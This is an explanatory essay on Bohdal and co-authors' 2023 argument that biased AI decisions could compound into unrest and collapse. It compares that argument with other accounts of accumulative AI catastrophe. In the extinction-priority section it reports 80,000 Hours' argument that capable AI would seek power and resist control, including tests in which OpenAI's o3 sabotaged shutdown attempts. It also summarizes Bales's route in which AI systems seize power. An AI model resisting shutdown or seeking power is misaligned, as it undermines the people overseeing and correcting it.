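# Ondrej Bohdal on unfair AI as a long-term risk to society

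## Bohdal's argument, from biased decisions to social collapse

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Ondrej Bohdal and three co-authors argued that unfair artificial intelligence could endanger whole societies, as well as harming the people it treats badly today. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a longer prison sentence, and researchers have found that a number of these models treat one group of people worse than another. Bohdal and his co-authors argued that if nobody fixes this, bias can grow from one generation of models to the next, because biased decisions affect the data developers use to build later models. Groups that the systems keep excluding may eventually protest or fight. In a country already strained by drought or poverty, the added resentment could contribute to social collapse.

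Bohdal makes the argument in a single paper, *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, written with Timothy Hospedales, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez. Bohdal and Barez were the main contributors. The paper has two versions, from April and July 2023. In the July version, the consequences of unfair AI extend as far as existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This is roughly how the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defined the term in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

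Bohdal came to the subject as a technical researcher. According to his website, he finished a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh under Hospedales in February 2024 and held a postdoctoral post there from May 2023 to May 2024. Since then he has worked at Samsung Research on fitting generative AI models to individual users. The work he lists since the 2023 paper is technical. The closest to that paper is FairTune, a 2024 method for making medical image analysis fairer. *K-Merge* (2026), by Shenaj, Bohdal and colleagues, is more typical of his recent output. It deals with how a phone with little storage can combine the small add-on modules that adapt a language model to new tasks.

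### What counts as unfair

Fairness here means group fairness, the requirement that a system's decisions or errors fall at similar rates on different groups of people. There are several ways to make that exact. One that the 2023 paper mentions is equal opportunity, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It looks only at the people who merit a yes. In lending these are the applicants who would pay the loan back, and the lender has to accept them at the same rate whichever group they belong to:

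Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and A is the applicant's group. Suppose 100 people who would repay apply from each of two groups, and the lender accepts 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. The gap of 20 percentage points between the acceptance rates measures how far the lender falls short of equal opportunity.

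A simpler rule, known as demographic parity, would be to accept the same share of applicants from each group, qualified or not. Hardt and colleagues reject this rule for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by picking carefully in one group and at random in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And if the groups repay at different rates, the rule would forbid even a model that predicted every repayment correctly.

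In criminal justice, a different error does the harm, when a model labels someone as likely to reoffend who would not have done so. For such cases, Hardt and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires the rates of false alarms and of correct predictions to be the same in both groups.

Equal opportunity doesn't account for how past decisions affect who is qualified, which matters in the long run. If years of refused loans and missed jobs have left group B with 50 qualified applicants where it would otherwise have had 100, a lender who accepts 40 of the 50 passes the test, because 40 of 50 is 80 percent. The acceptance rate doesn't reflect the harm to the people in group B who would otherwise have been qualified. Bohdal and his co-authors are concerned with this kind of change over time, which a single check on a single model will miss.

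### How the bias is supposed to grow

Bohdal's argument begins with a feedback loop in which a model's decisions change the world and data from the changed world train the next model. A refused mortgage changes what a family owns ten years later, and the lender's files will contain no record of whether that family would have paid. The paper uses criminal sentencing as its example. If a model overrates the danger posed by defendants from group B, judges who rely on it give that group longer sentences. The sentences enter the record, and the people who serve them have worse chances of finding work and housing. When developers train a replacement on the newer records, the link between group B and bad outcomes is stronger than it was in the old model's training data. Judges then use the replacement's advice in later cases.

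Bias amplification, a model's tendency to make decisions more skewed between groups than its training data, is a separate effect that adds to this one. A model that copied the skew in its data exactly would still pass on any damage its predecessor had done, but a model that amplifies the skew adds more damage each time.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) isolated amplification in controlled experiments. They took standard sets of small images, randomly split the image classes into a "positive" and a "negative" half, and inverted some of the images, so that inverted and normal images formed two artificial groups. By choosing how often to invert positive and negative images, they could set the bias in the data to any strength. If 20 percent of the inverted images are positive, a model that labels 20 percent of them positive reproduces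 the bias, while one that labels only 15 percent positive amplifies it. The models amplified the bias at every intermediate level they tried.

The models probably amplified the bias because inversion is much easier to detect than the difference between a shirt and a coat, so a model trained to classify accurately will rely on it. When the group was harder to recognize than the class, the models dampened the bias early in training. Amplification is therefore common, but it depends on the task, the size of the model and the amount of data, and developers have some control over it. Hall and colleagues trained each model only once on a fixed set of data, so they did not test what happens when a model's outputs shape the next set.

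### From many biased systems to unrest

Bohdal and his co-authors expect the loop to extend beyond one institution, with biases in hiring, credit, health care and education feeding one another. Someone whom a hiring model rejects earns less, and a credit model then rates them a higher risk because of their low income. Without credit, it is harder to pay for training or to move to a district with better schools and clinics. This can happen even if none of the models uses the person's group as an input. Hardt and colleagues explain that deleting that information does not help much because other features in the data, taken together, often reveal it. Lenders have good reason to consider some of these features, such as income, address and schooling, so each institution can defend its own model while the combined effect on one group gets worse.

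The authors argue that institutions will find it hard to remove such systems once they depend on them. The paper cites reports on labour shortages and on how much money AI could save governments, and both suggest a motive for adopting the systems and keeping them. An agency that has cut the staff who used to read applications by hand can't switch off its model as soon as an audit finds a bias. It has to keep using the model while it looks for a replacement, which will probably learn from records the old model helped to produce.

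Bohdal and his co-authors then argue that people who are repeatedly excluded in several parts of their lives may come to see the whole social order as rigged. They draw on a review of the psychology of unfairness and radicalization and on histories of the French Revolution, India's independence movement and the Arab Spring. In their account, people protest first, and violence may follow if protest changes nothing.

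This step requires more than unfairness. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, while the 20-point gap is visible only to someone with the figures for both groups. People can hardly organize against a pattern that nobody has shown them. In the paper's historical cases, people had an obvious target for their grievance, whether a king, a colonial government or a president. Bias spread across hundreds of lenders, employers and clinics has no such target unless journalists, auditors or political movements provide one. That could delay the reaction. It could also turn people's anger on the state in general, which would fit the paper's argument.

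Bohdal and his co-authors treat biased AI as a social stressor, a lasting pressure that raises tension in a society, and they expect it to act together with other stressors, mainly climate change. Their example is Syria, where a severe drought came before the civil war, though how much the drought contributed is disputed. A country that could cope with either a bad harvest or a resentful minority might not cope with both at once.

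The last step, from unrest in one country to a danger for civilization, requires unrest to break out in many countries at about the same time. There is some support for this, since institutions in different countries may buy similar AI systems and so make similar mistakes, and climate change also affects many countries. But even a worldwide breakdown would not automatically be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts a collapse as existential only if humanity never recovers from it. He thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so he asks anyone who describes a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would fail. An argument that runs from bias to unrest to collapse still needs that explanation. Without it, the conclusion is a terrible period of history, which is worth worrying about but is not an existential catastrophe.

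### The formula and what it can bear

The authors put the compounding into a toy model, legible in the April version:

risk ~ β^t

β is the rate at which bias amplifies, and t is time, which one can count in rounds of retraining. If β is above 1, the risk grows by the same factor each round. If β is exactly 1, the risk stays constant, and if β is below 1, it shrinks toward zero.

If β = 1.05, meaning 5 percent growth per round, and the lending gap from before stands in for risk, the formula gives a gap of 20 × 1.05^t points after t rounds. Both assumptions are purely illustrative. Group A's acceptance rate stays at 80 percent throughout, so the gap widens only if group B's rate falls.

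| Rounds of retraining | Gap (points) | Group B acceptance rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 47.4 |
| 20 | 53.1 | 26.9 |
| 28 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| 29 | 82.3 | −2.3 |

After 10 rounds the gap has grown from 20 points to about 33. The first round adds only one point, and nobody comparing one model with its immediate predecessor would have seen a dramatic change. This calculation is useful because it shows how a bias that looks tolerable at each step can become large if every step starts from the last.

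The final row is impossible. With group A's acceptance rate at 80 percent, the gap cannot exceed 80 points, because a lender cannot accept less than 0 percent of group B's qualified applicants. The formula passes that limit at round 29 because it keeps β constant, but a real β would have to change as the bias grew. Hall and colleagues found in their clothing pictures that amplification generally rose with the bias in the data until the bias was near its maximum, then fell to zero, because a complete bias has no room to grow. In their harder picture set, the models even slightly reduced a complete bias.

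The formula shows that the gap widens but cannot forecast by how much, because the result depends on the assumed pattern and rate of growth. If the 5 percent growth rate shrinks in proportion to the room left below 80 points, the gap reaches about 28 points after 10 rounds and 47 after 29. Under the simple formula, the gap after 10 rounds is 24 points with β at 1.02 and 52 points with β at 1.10. These results describe very different societies, though all are consistent with the claim that bias compounds.

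The expression β^t also leaves out drought, unemployment and distrust of government, although the argument needs these other stressors to get from a lending gap to a riot. It also omits regulators, lawsuits, competitors who notice good customers being turned away, and developers who measure the gap and correct it, all of which would lower β, perhaps below 1.

### What changed between April and July

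The April version goes no further than protest and social tension. It concludes that growing systemic unfairness can "act as a social stressor and trigger protests". Bohdal and his co-authors sound fairly hopeful there. They believe that society can avoid the severe risks with care and much more research, because both researchers and the institutions that deploy AI take a strong interest in fairness.

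The July version adds violence and civil war to the possible consequences of AI-driven exclusion and refers to "existential implications". It also has a new section on AI safety, the field concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from highly capable AI. That section places the paper between fairness and safety researchers, who have often disagreed about which dangers should come first. The new references include work on the misuse of drug-discovery software and on interpretability, the attempt to find out what the internal parts of a model compute. One of the interpretability studies traces gender bias inside language models, applying a safety research method to a fairness problem.

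The July version differs partly because the authors prepared it for the proceedings of the 2023 Stanford Existential Risks Conference. In *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, the editors, Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards (2023), describe a concern shared by many of the contributions that known existential risks may interact, and that several disasters humanity could survive one at a time may together threaten its survival. An account in which biased software, drought and unrest make one another worse fits that concern. Still, the steps the authors added in July are the furthest from anything a machine-learning experiment can test.

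### What the authors want done

The July version ends with three recommendations. The first is a "science of iterative bias amplification", which would study how the decisions of today's systems shape the training data of later ones and so affect fairness over many rounds. In terms of the toy model, this means finding out what β is, when it exceeds 1 and what lowers it. Researchers have begun on related questions. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), for example, works out when a fairer lending policy serves both lender and borrowers better once credit scores have responded to it. In April, Bohdal and his co-authors had also asked for benchmarks and simulators that cover several rounds of training, since testing one model at one moment cannot show a trend.

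They also want foundational synthetic datasets, which are artificial data that developers could use for a model's first general training without teaching it the biases in historical records. Whoever makes the data can decide how strongly group and outcome are correlated, much as Hall and colleagues did with their inverted pictures. But somebody has to choose which pattern is fair, and people disagree about that. The protection may also be lost later, since a bank that adapts a fairly trained model to its own loan files is exposing it to historical records again.

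The remaining recommendation is regulation, with monitoring that continues after a system goes into use. The April version gives more detail on what this could involve: a human in the loop for critical decisions, outside audits, and a rule that institutions buy only systems extensively tested for bias. Monitoring addresses the feedback loop most directly, because a model can pass every test before release and become unfair later as the population changes. But monitoring is difficult, because computing the equal-opportunity gap requires knowing how many rejected applicants would have repaid, and the lender never finds out. Someone would have to track whether those applicants repay loans from other lenders, or persuade lenders to approve a few applicants the model would reject.

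## Whether present harms or future catastrophe should come first

Audits, synthetic datasets and years of monitoring take money and expert time, and researchers disagree about whether unfair AI should get those resources first. The AI ethics community, made up of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with bias, accountability and other harms of deployed systems, would start with unfair AI. Many in the AI safety community would start with preventing human extinction. Bohdal and his co-authors share the ethics community's concern with unfairness, but they are alarmed by it for a reason more typical of the safety community, its long-term risk to society.

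### The case for present harms

Ethics researchers can point to people AI has already harmed. Bohdal and his co-authors cite an investigation of mortgage lending in which applicants of colour were 40 to 80 percent more likely to be refused than white applicants. They also cite a study of health-management software that gave Black patients the same risk score as white patients who were less sick. People in this position usually have no say in which system assesses them and few ways to contest the result.

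The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued for putting present harms first in a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously, but it objects to ranking them by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. Because that number is almost unlimited, even a 1 percent chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only people alive now. By this reasoning, a government would never have reason to fix a discriminatory lending model first, however many people it hurt. AlgorithmWatch replies that basic rights limit what anyone may do to a person, no matter how much others would benefit.

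AlgorithmWatch also distrusts the 1 percent estimate, because nobody can run repeated trials of superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) the way they can toss a coin many times to check its odds. The probabilities come from expert opinion, and multiplying them by trillions of future people does not make them more reliable.

Talk of extinction can also benefit AI companies. A company that funds research on a hypothetical superintelligence looks responsible and loses nothing, whereas a rule against biased hiring software would cost it money now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru made this criticism more sharply in an October 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accusing the heads of AI companies of marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and escape liability under existing laws.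 A month later, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, raised the separate worry that talk of doom draws attention away from AI's immediate threats, as reported by Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

### The case for preventing extinction

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on choosing careers, ranks the danger from advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that companies are building systems to carry out longer and longer tasks, which means building systems that pursue long-term goals. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach if the system is switched off, so a capable system would have reason to gain power and resist control whatever its goal. Developers also do not know how to give a system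 exactly the goal they intend. 80,000 Hours cites tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged attempts to shut it down, but calls the evidence so far "far from definitive".

The case for putting future catastrophe first rests on the scale and permanence of the loss. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent and about eight billion people are alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives, not counting future generations. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the almost unlimited future populations that AlgorithmWatch objects to, though it still depends on the 1 percent. A bank can retrain a biased model and compensate at least some of the people it turned away, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone, so safety researchers want to act before the evidence is conclusive.

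They also think there is little time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, including his own. He contrasts this pace with the slowness of political institutions.

Some people who share the worry want much more than self-regulation. In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement has about 134,000 signatures. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signers.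 Gebru's charge may fit executives who ask to police themselves, but it applies poorly to people campaigning to ban the technology those executives are trying to build.

### Where Bohdal and his co-authors stand

In the July version, Bohdal and his co-authors call their approach "relatively unique" in existential-risk writing because it concerns AI already in common use, while most of that literature concerns highly intelligent AI whose goals conflict with human values. The word "relatively" is needed because *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had also connected existing AI to existential risk a year earlier. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which Dori-Hacohen co-wrote, argues that a focus on artificial general intelligence makes it harder for researchers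 to choose good goals.

Bohdal and his co-authors write that unfair AI and misaligned AI "both present risks and deserve significant attention", and they do not rank one above the other. They also summarize safety researchers' fears, including deception, power-seeking and competition between developers that favours AI with undesirable traits, without disputing them.

An ethics researcher could still object to the reason Bohdal and his co-authors give for caring about fairness. Unfairly refusing an applicant is wrong even if the applicant never protests. In an argument based on social collapse, the refusal matters because the applicant might one day riot and endanger other people. AlgorithmWatch makes a related complaint about longtermist philosophy, which gives great weight to the far future. It says longtermism treats people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves. The argument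 from collapse also provides no reason to help a group too small or too frightened to rebel. A government that cared only about stability might decide that more police were cheaper than fairer models.

The best reply is that Bohdal and his co-authors never say that collapse is what makes unfairness wrong. Their paper opens with the harm biased systems do to people now. Collapse is an additional reason to address unfairness, and it may persuade readers who worry about catastrophe but have thought little about fairness. AlgorithmWatch itself describes a chain from human rights violations to democratic erosion to a society unable to deal with existential threats, and nobody would accuse it of caring about rights only for that reason. This reply seems right, but present harm is still the only reason that covers the quiet minority, so anyone who argues from collapse alone leaves that minority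 out.

Safety researchers instead object that the path from a biased model to a permanent catastrophe is long and that nobody has estimated its probability. Suppose five things have to happen: bias compounds, it spreads across institutions, the excluded groups revolt, revolts break out in many countries together, and civilization never recovers. If each has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of the whole sequence is about 3 percent. If each has one chance in five, it is about 0.03 percent. Bohdal and his co-authors offer no numbers that would help to choose between these figures, since their toy formula describes the growth of bias and not the odds of collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also left estimates of likelihood to later work. Even with a reliable estimate, a funder deciding where to spend money would need to know how much of the risk a given amount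 of fairness work removes, and how much the same money would achieve if spent on controlling advanced AI.

One reply is that the misalignment argument also depends on a series of steps. In the 80,000 Hours version, companies must build systems with long-term goals, and those systems must seek power and succeed. Any probability given to these steps is also a matter of judgment. AlgorithmWatch suspects that risk analysts give too little weight to dangers that pass through institutions because such dangers are harder to model, though it admits that showing this would take empirical research. Fairness work also helps people even if no catastrophe comes, so it can be worth doing even if its effect on existential risk is very small.

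These are good reasons to study the path and to do fairness work. They don't show that someone whose only aim is to reduce existential risk should choose fairness work, so the safety objection stands on that point. This doesn't conflict with what Bohdal and his co-authors ask for, which is only that both problems get significant attention. A reader who wanted to use their paper to justify moving existential-risk funding into fairness would need the missing estimate.

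### Whether the two concerns compete

The dispute over whether to put present harms or future catastrophe first is less serious if people can worry about both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, responds to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk by questioning why anyone should have to choose. Critics think people end up choosing anyway, because attention and money are limited.

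In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question both claims behind this distraction argument. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives. The second is that those effects draw effort away from present harms. For instance, existential worry need not have caused the rise in investment, since a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster AI development then made people worry more about existential risk. But they grant that some distraction is possible when people discuss existential risk very abstractly, consider only systems that do not exist, and explicitly play down current harms.

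Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

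These are the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could produce a change that large, corrected for the study's many comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
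| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and mostly did not make them less worried about immediate harm. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, on the forum LessWrong, treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the results are too mixed to prove that.

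The study also tested individuals who had just read a few headlines. A voter can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

There is little evidence that concern about future catastrophe draws money and attention away from present harms. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, but it gives no comparable figure for AI ethics and no evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to ethics. It also notes that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich was later one of four senators leading the US Senate's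 forums on AI policy. This is a channel of influence, but it doesn't show that the forums spent less time on bias as a result.

AI safety campaigners may also have a practical reason to discuss present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about harms close to people's lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems. Discrimination is not among their examples, so such a change of message might do little to promote fairness.

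In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom and found that safety and ethics researchers form clearly separate communities. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 609 of these, or 9.5 percent, contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9 percent of the possible pairings of a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the community labels.

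Some of their other figures make the divide look less stark. They stress that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the communities, but the share was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship records also cannot show whether researchers who seldom write together are taking money or attention from each other.

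The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has tried to give the safety and ethics communities a common venue. Roytburg and Miller welcome this, but point out that the association's call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks. They also suggest shared benchmarks that the two communities could work on together, such as one that a model passes only if it both withstands attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly.

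## Other accounts of how ordinary AI harms could add up to catastrophe

A shared benchmark would connect safety and ethics research in practice. Several researchers, including Bohdal, have also tried to connect them in theory by working out how ordinary AI harms could end in catastrophe without a superintelligence suddenly seizing power. The other accounts start from different harms, and most don't depend on a revolt. Some also explain how social breakdown could become permanent, a question Bohdal's argument leaves open.

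### Making other disasters more likely

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI can create structural risk by reshaping the social environment. They argued that this is missed by the usual focus in the 2010s on misuse, where someone does harm with a system on purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. A new technology can push sensible people into dangerous decisions while working exactly as designed. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilize its whole army quickly or not at all. Some historians think this helped to cause the war.

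Their main AI example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping enough weapons hidden or protected to strike back. If AI helps a rival track its submarines and missiles, the state may fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, which could lead to a war that involves no AI.

In such cases, changing one person's or one company's behaviour barely reduces the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, however, mention "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that single companies or countries can reasonably tackle themselves. Bohdal and his co-authors give a reason to doubt that companies can. A lender that repairs its own model still inherits the effects of biased hiring elsewhere. The claim about countries is more plausible, because one country could regulate all its lenders and employers together without the international agreement that nuclear stability requires.

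Zwetsloot and Dafoe were not writing about extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, makes that connection with a concept from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk factor is something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to withstand. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. The size of a risk factor is a difference between two probabilities:

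P(catastrophe | factor present) − P(catastrophe | factor absent)

Distrust of health officials can make the end of civilization more likely, even if it could never end civilization by itself. For example, if an engineered pandemic had a 1 percent chance of ending civilization in a society that trusts its health officials and a 1.1 percent chance in one that doesn't (these numbers are made up), distrust would add a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

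Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how existing AI affects power and information. Competition over AI between states can become an arms race, which raises the risk of war and diverts money and attention from other dangers. Technology companies can grow strong enough to resist regulation. In 2021, for instance, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would have made it pay for their content. AI also gives governments new ways to watch their citizens, and at the extreme a repressive regime could become permanent, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives. Recommendation algorithms that reward anger help polarize the public and spread falsehoods, which makes it harder for a society to agree on a response to a pandemic or climate change.

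Their map of causes has no path that begins with biased decisions, but one is easy to add. Suppose a health-management model has given a minority worse care for years, as in one of the cases that Bohdal and his co-authors cite. Its members would have good reason to distrust the health service, and in a severe pandemic fewer of them might accept a vaccine or a quarantine. This seems to me stronger than the argument about civil war, because it doesn't depend on a revolt or a collapse caused by unrest.

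 It also claims less, because it makes unfairness one influence among many on a danger that comes from somewhere else.

### Many harms and a weakened society

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from AI is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

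Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis with systems analysis, which treats the world as a set of connected parts and traces how disturbances spread between them. Feedback or a chain of failures can amplify a small disturbance, as when one failed power station overloads its neighbours. Past some threshold, the whole system changes state abruptly. She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In one of her feedback loops, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

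Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals can turn household devices against national infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

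Kasirzadeh includes discrimination in her general list of AI's social risks, but it has only a small part in her scenario, as discriminatory profiling under violations of rights. People riot in her scenario because the grid has failed, while in Bohdal's argument their revolt brings the society down. Her scenario could therefore happen in a country where nobody had yet rebelled, provided its institutions were fragile enough.

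Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can quickly become global, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world recovered from most of the disruption Covid caused. Bohdal's account has the same gap. Kasirzadeh is thanked for comments in the April version of the 2023 paper but not in the July version. She does not cite Bohdal in her own paper.

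Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where the weak points are. HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. INTERACTION is the claim that these harms make one another much worse. If H stands for the amount of harm, the total from n harms acting together is much greater than the sum of what each would do alone:

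H(1, 2, …, n) ≫ H(1) + H(2) + … + H(n)

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, aims only to show that each claim is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission could fail without predicting that it will.

The harms Bales lists include cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth, but not algorithmic bias. He argues that these harms interact, because some reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. Repeated emergencies exhaust its institutions, disinformation makes agreement harder, and rich people who can buy private hospital care and live in gated communities have less reason to fix society's problems. Inequality can also produce unrest. Drawing on work by Turchin and by Acemoglu and Johnson, Bales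 describes ambitious people who cannot get into the elite and try to overthrow it, with support from a wider public that inequality has alienated.

That last mechanism would help Bohdal's argument, which includes many aggrieved people but nobody to organize them. Hiring models that kept rejecting well-qualified graduates from one group could produce such frustrated leaders.

Bohdal's argument is strongest on HARMS, since researchers have documented bias in lending, hiring, sentencing and health care. These can count as different harms even though they all involve bias, because Bales allows any division that is natural and useful, and losing a job is different enough from getting the wrong medical treatment. INTERACTION is plausible too. Poor health makes it harder to study and work, and a drought is worse for people banks won't lend to. But Bohdal and his co-authors have no measurement showing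 that the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms.

Bohdal et al. support CATASTROPHE least, because they never explain why the damage from widespread civil war would last. Bales offers three routes to a lasting catastrophe: a few people or states gain extreme and durable power, people hand over so many decisions that nobody controls the outcome, or AI systems seize power from a society too weak to stop them. Bohdal et al. could use the first route. Unrest might weaken a country's institutions until a dictator took over, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might then keep the dictatorship in place indefinitely. But this would require AI much more capable than a mortgage-scoring model, so the argument would lose the focus on ordinary systems that they regard as its distinctive feature.

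### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen peacefully, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over its own future. Governments and companies have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI gets better at these tasks, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. This doesn't require any single breakthrough or a hostile AI system. Bales explains that people might go along with it because any company or country that refuses to delegate decisions to AI may lose out to one that does.

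*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of this as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs to it, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. Because no single system is at fault, much of the prevention would have to happen outside the laboratory, through decisions about how society adopts AI and how people without jobs get what they need.

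None of this requires unfairness between groups. Equal opportunity, the fairness criterion that compares how often qualified people in each group are accepted, would not detect the problem. An employer that replaced its whole workforce with AI would satisfy the criterion, because it would hire 0 percent of the qualified applicants from each group.

In Bohdal's argument, excluded people can still bring a country to a halt, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes them losing that ability. A strike does little to a company that has no workers, and a government with autonomous weapons does not need soldiers who are willing to fire on a crowd. If disempowerment went far enough, unfairness could get much worse without causing the collapse that Bohdal fears.

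*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh's scenario and this one for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Economic crises and wars could well interrupt that progress, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, data centres and a lot of electricity. Bohdal's argument needs a smaller version of the same assumption, that institutions keep using and retraining biased models through years of protest.

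### How unusual Bohdal's account is

The table sets the accounts side by side.

| Account | Main harms | Route to catastrophe | AI involved | Part played by unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohdal and colleagues | Biased decisions, alongside climate change | Unrest and civil war in many countries | Already common in 2023 | Main cause |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Dangerous incentives | Escalation, for example to nuclear war | Current and future | A problem for single companies or countries |
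| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Arms races, surveillance, bad information | Greater exposure to war, pandemics and other dangers | Existing and near-term | Not among the mapped causes |
| Kasirzadeh | Several social harms | Loss of resilience, then a trigger | More widespread and capable | Part of one harm |
| Bales | Several interacting harms | Concentrated power, loss of control or AI takeover | Much more capable | Economic inequality, not biased models |
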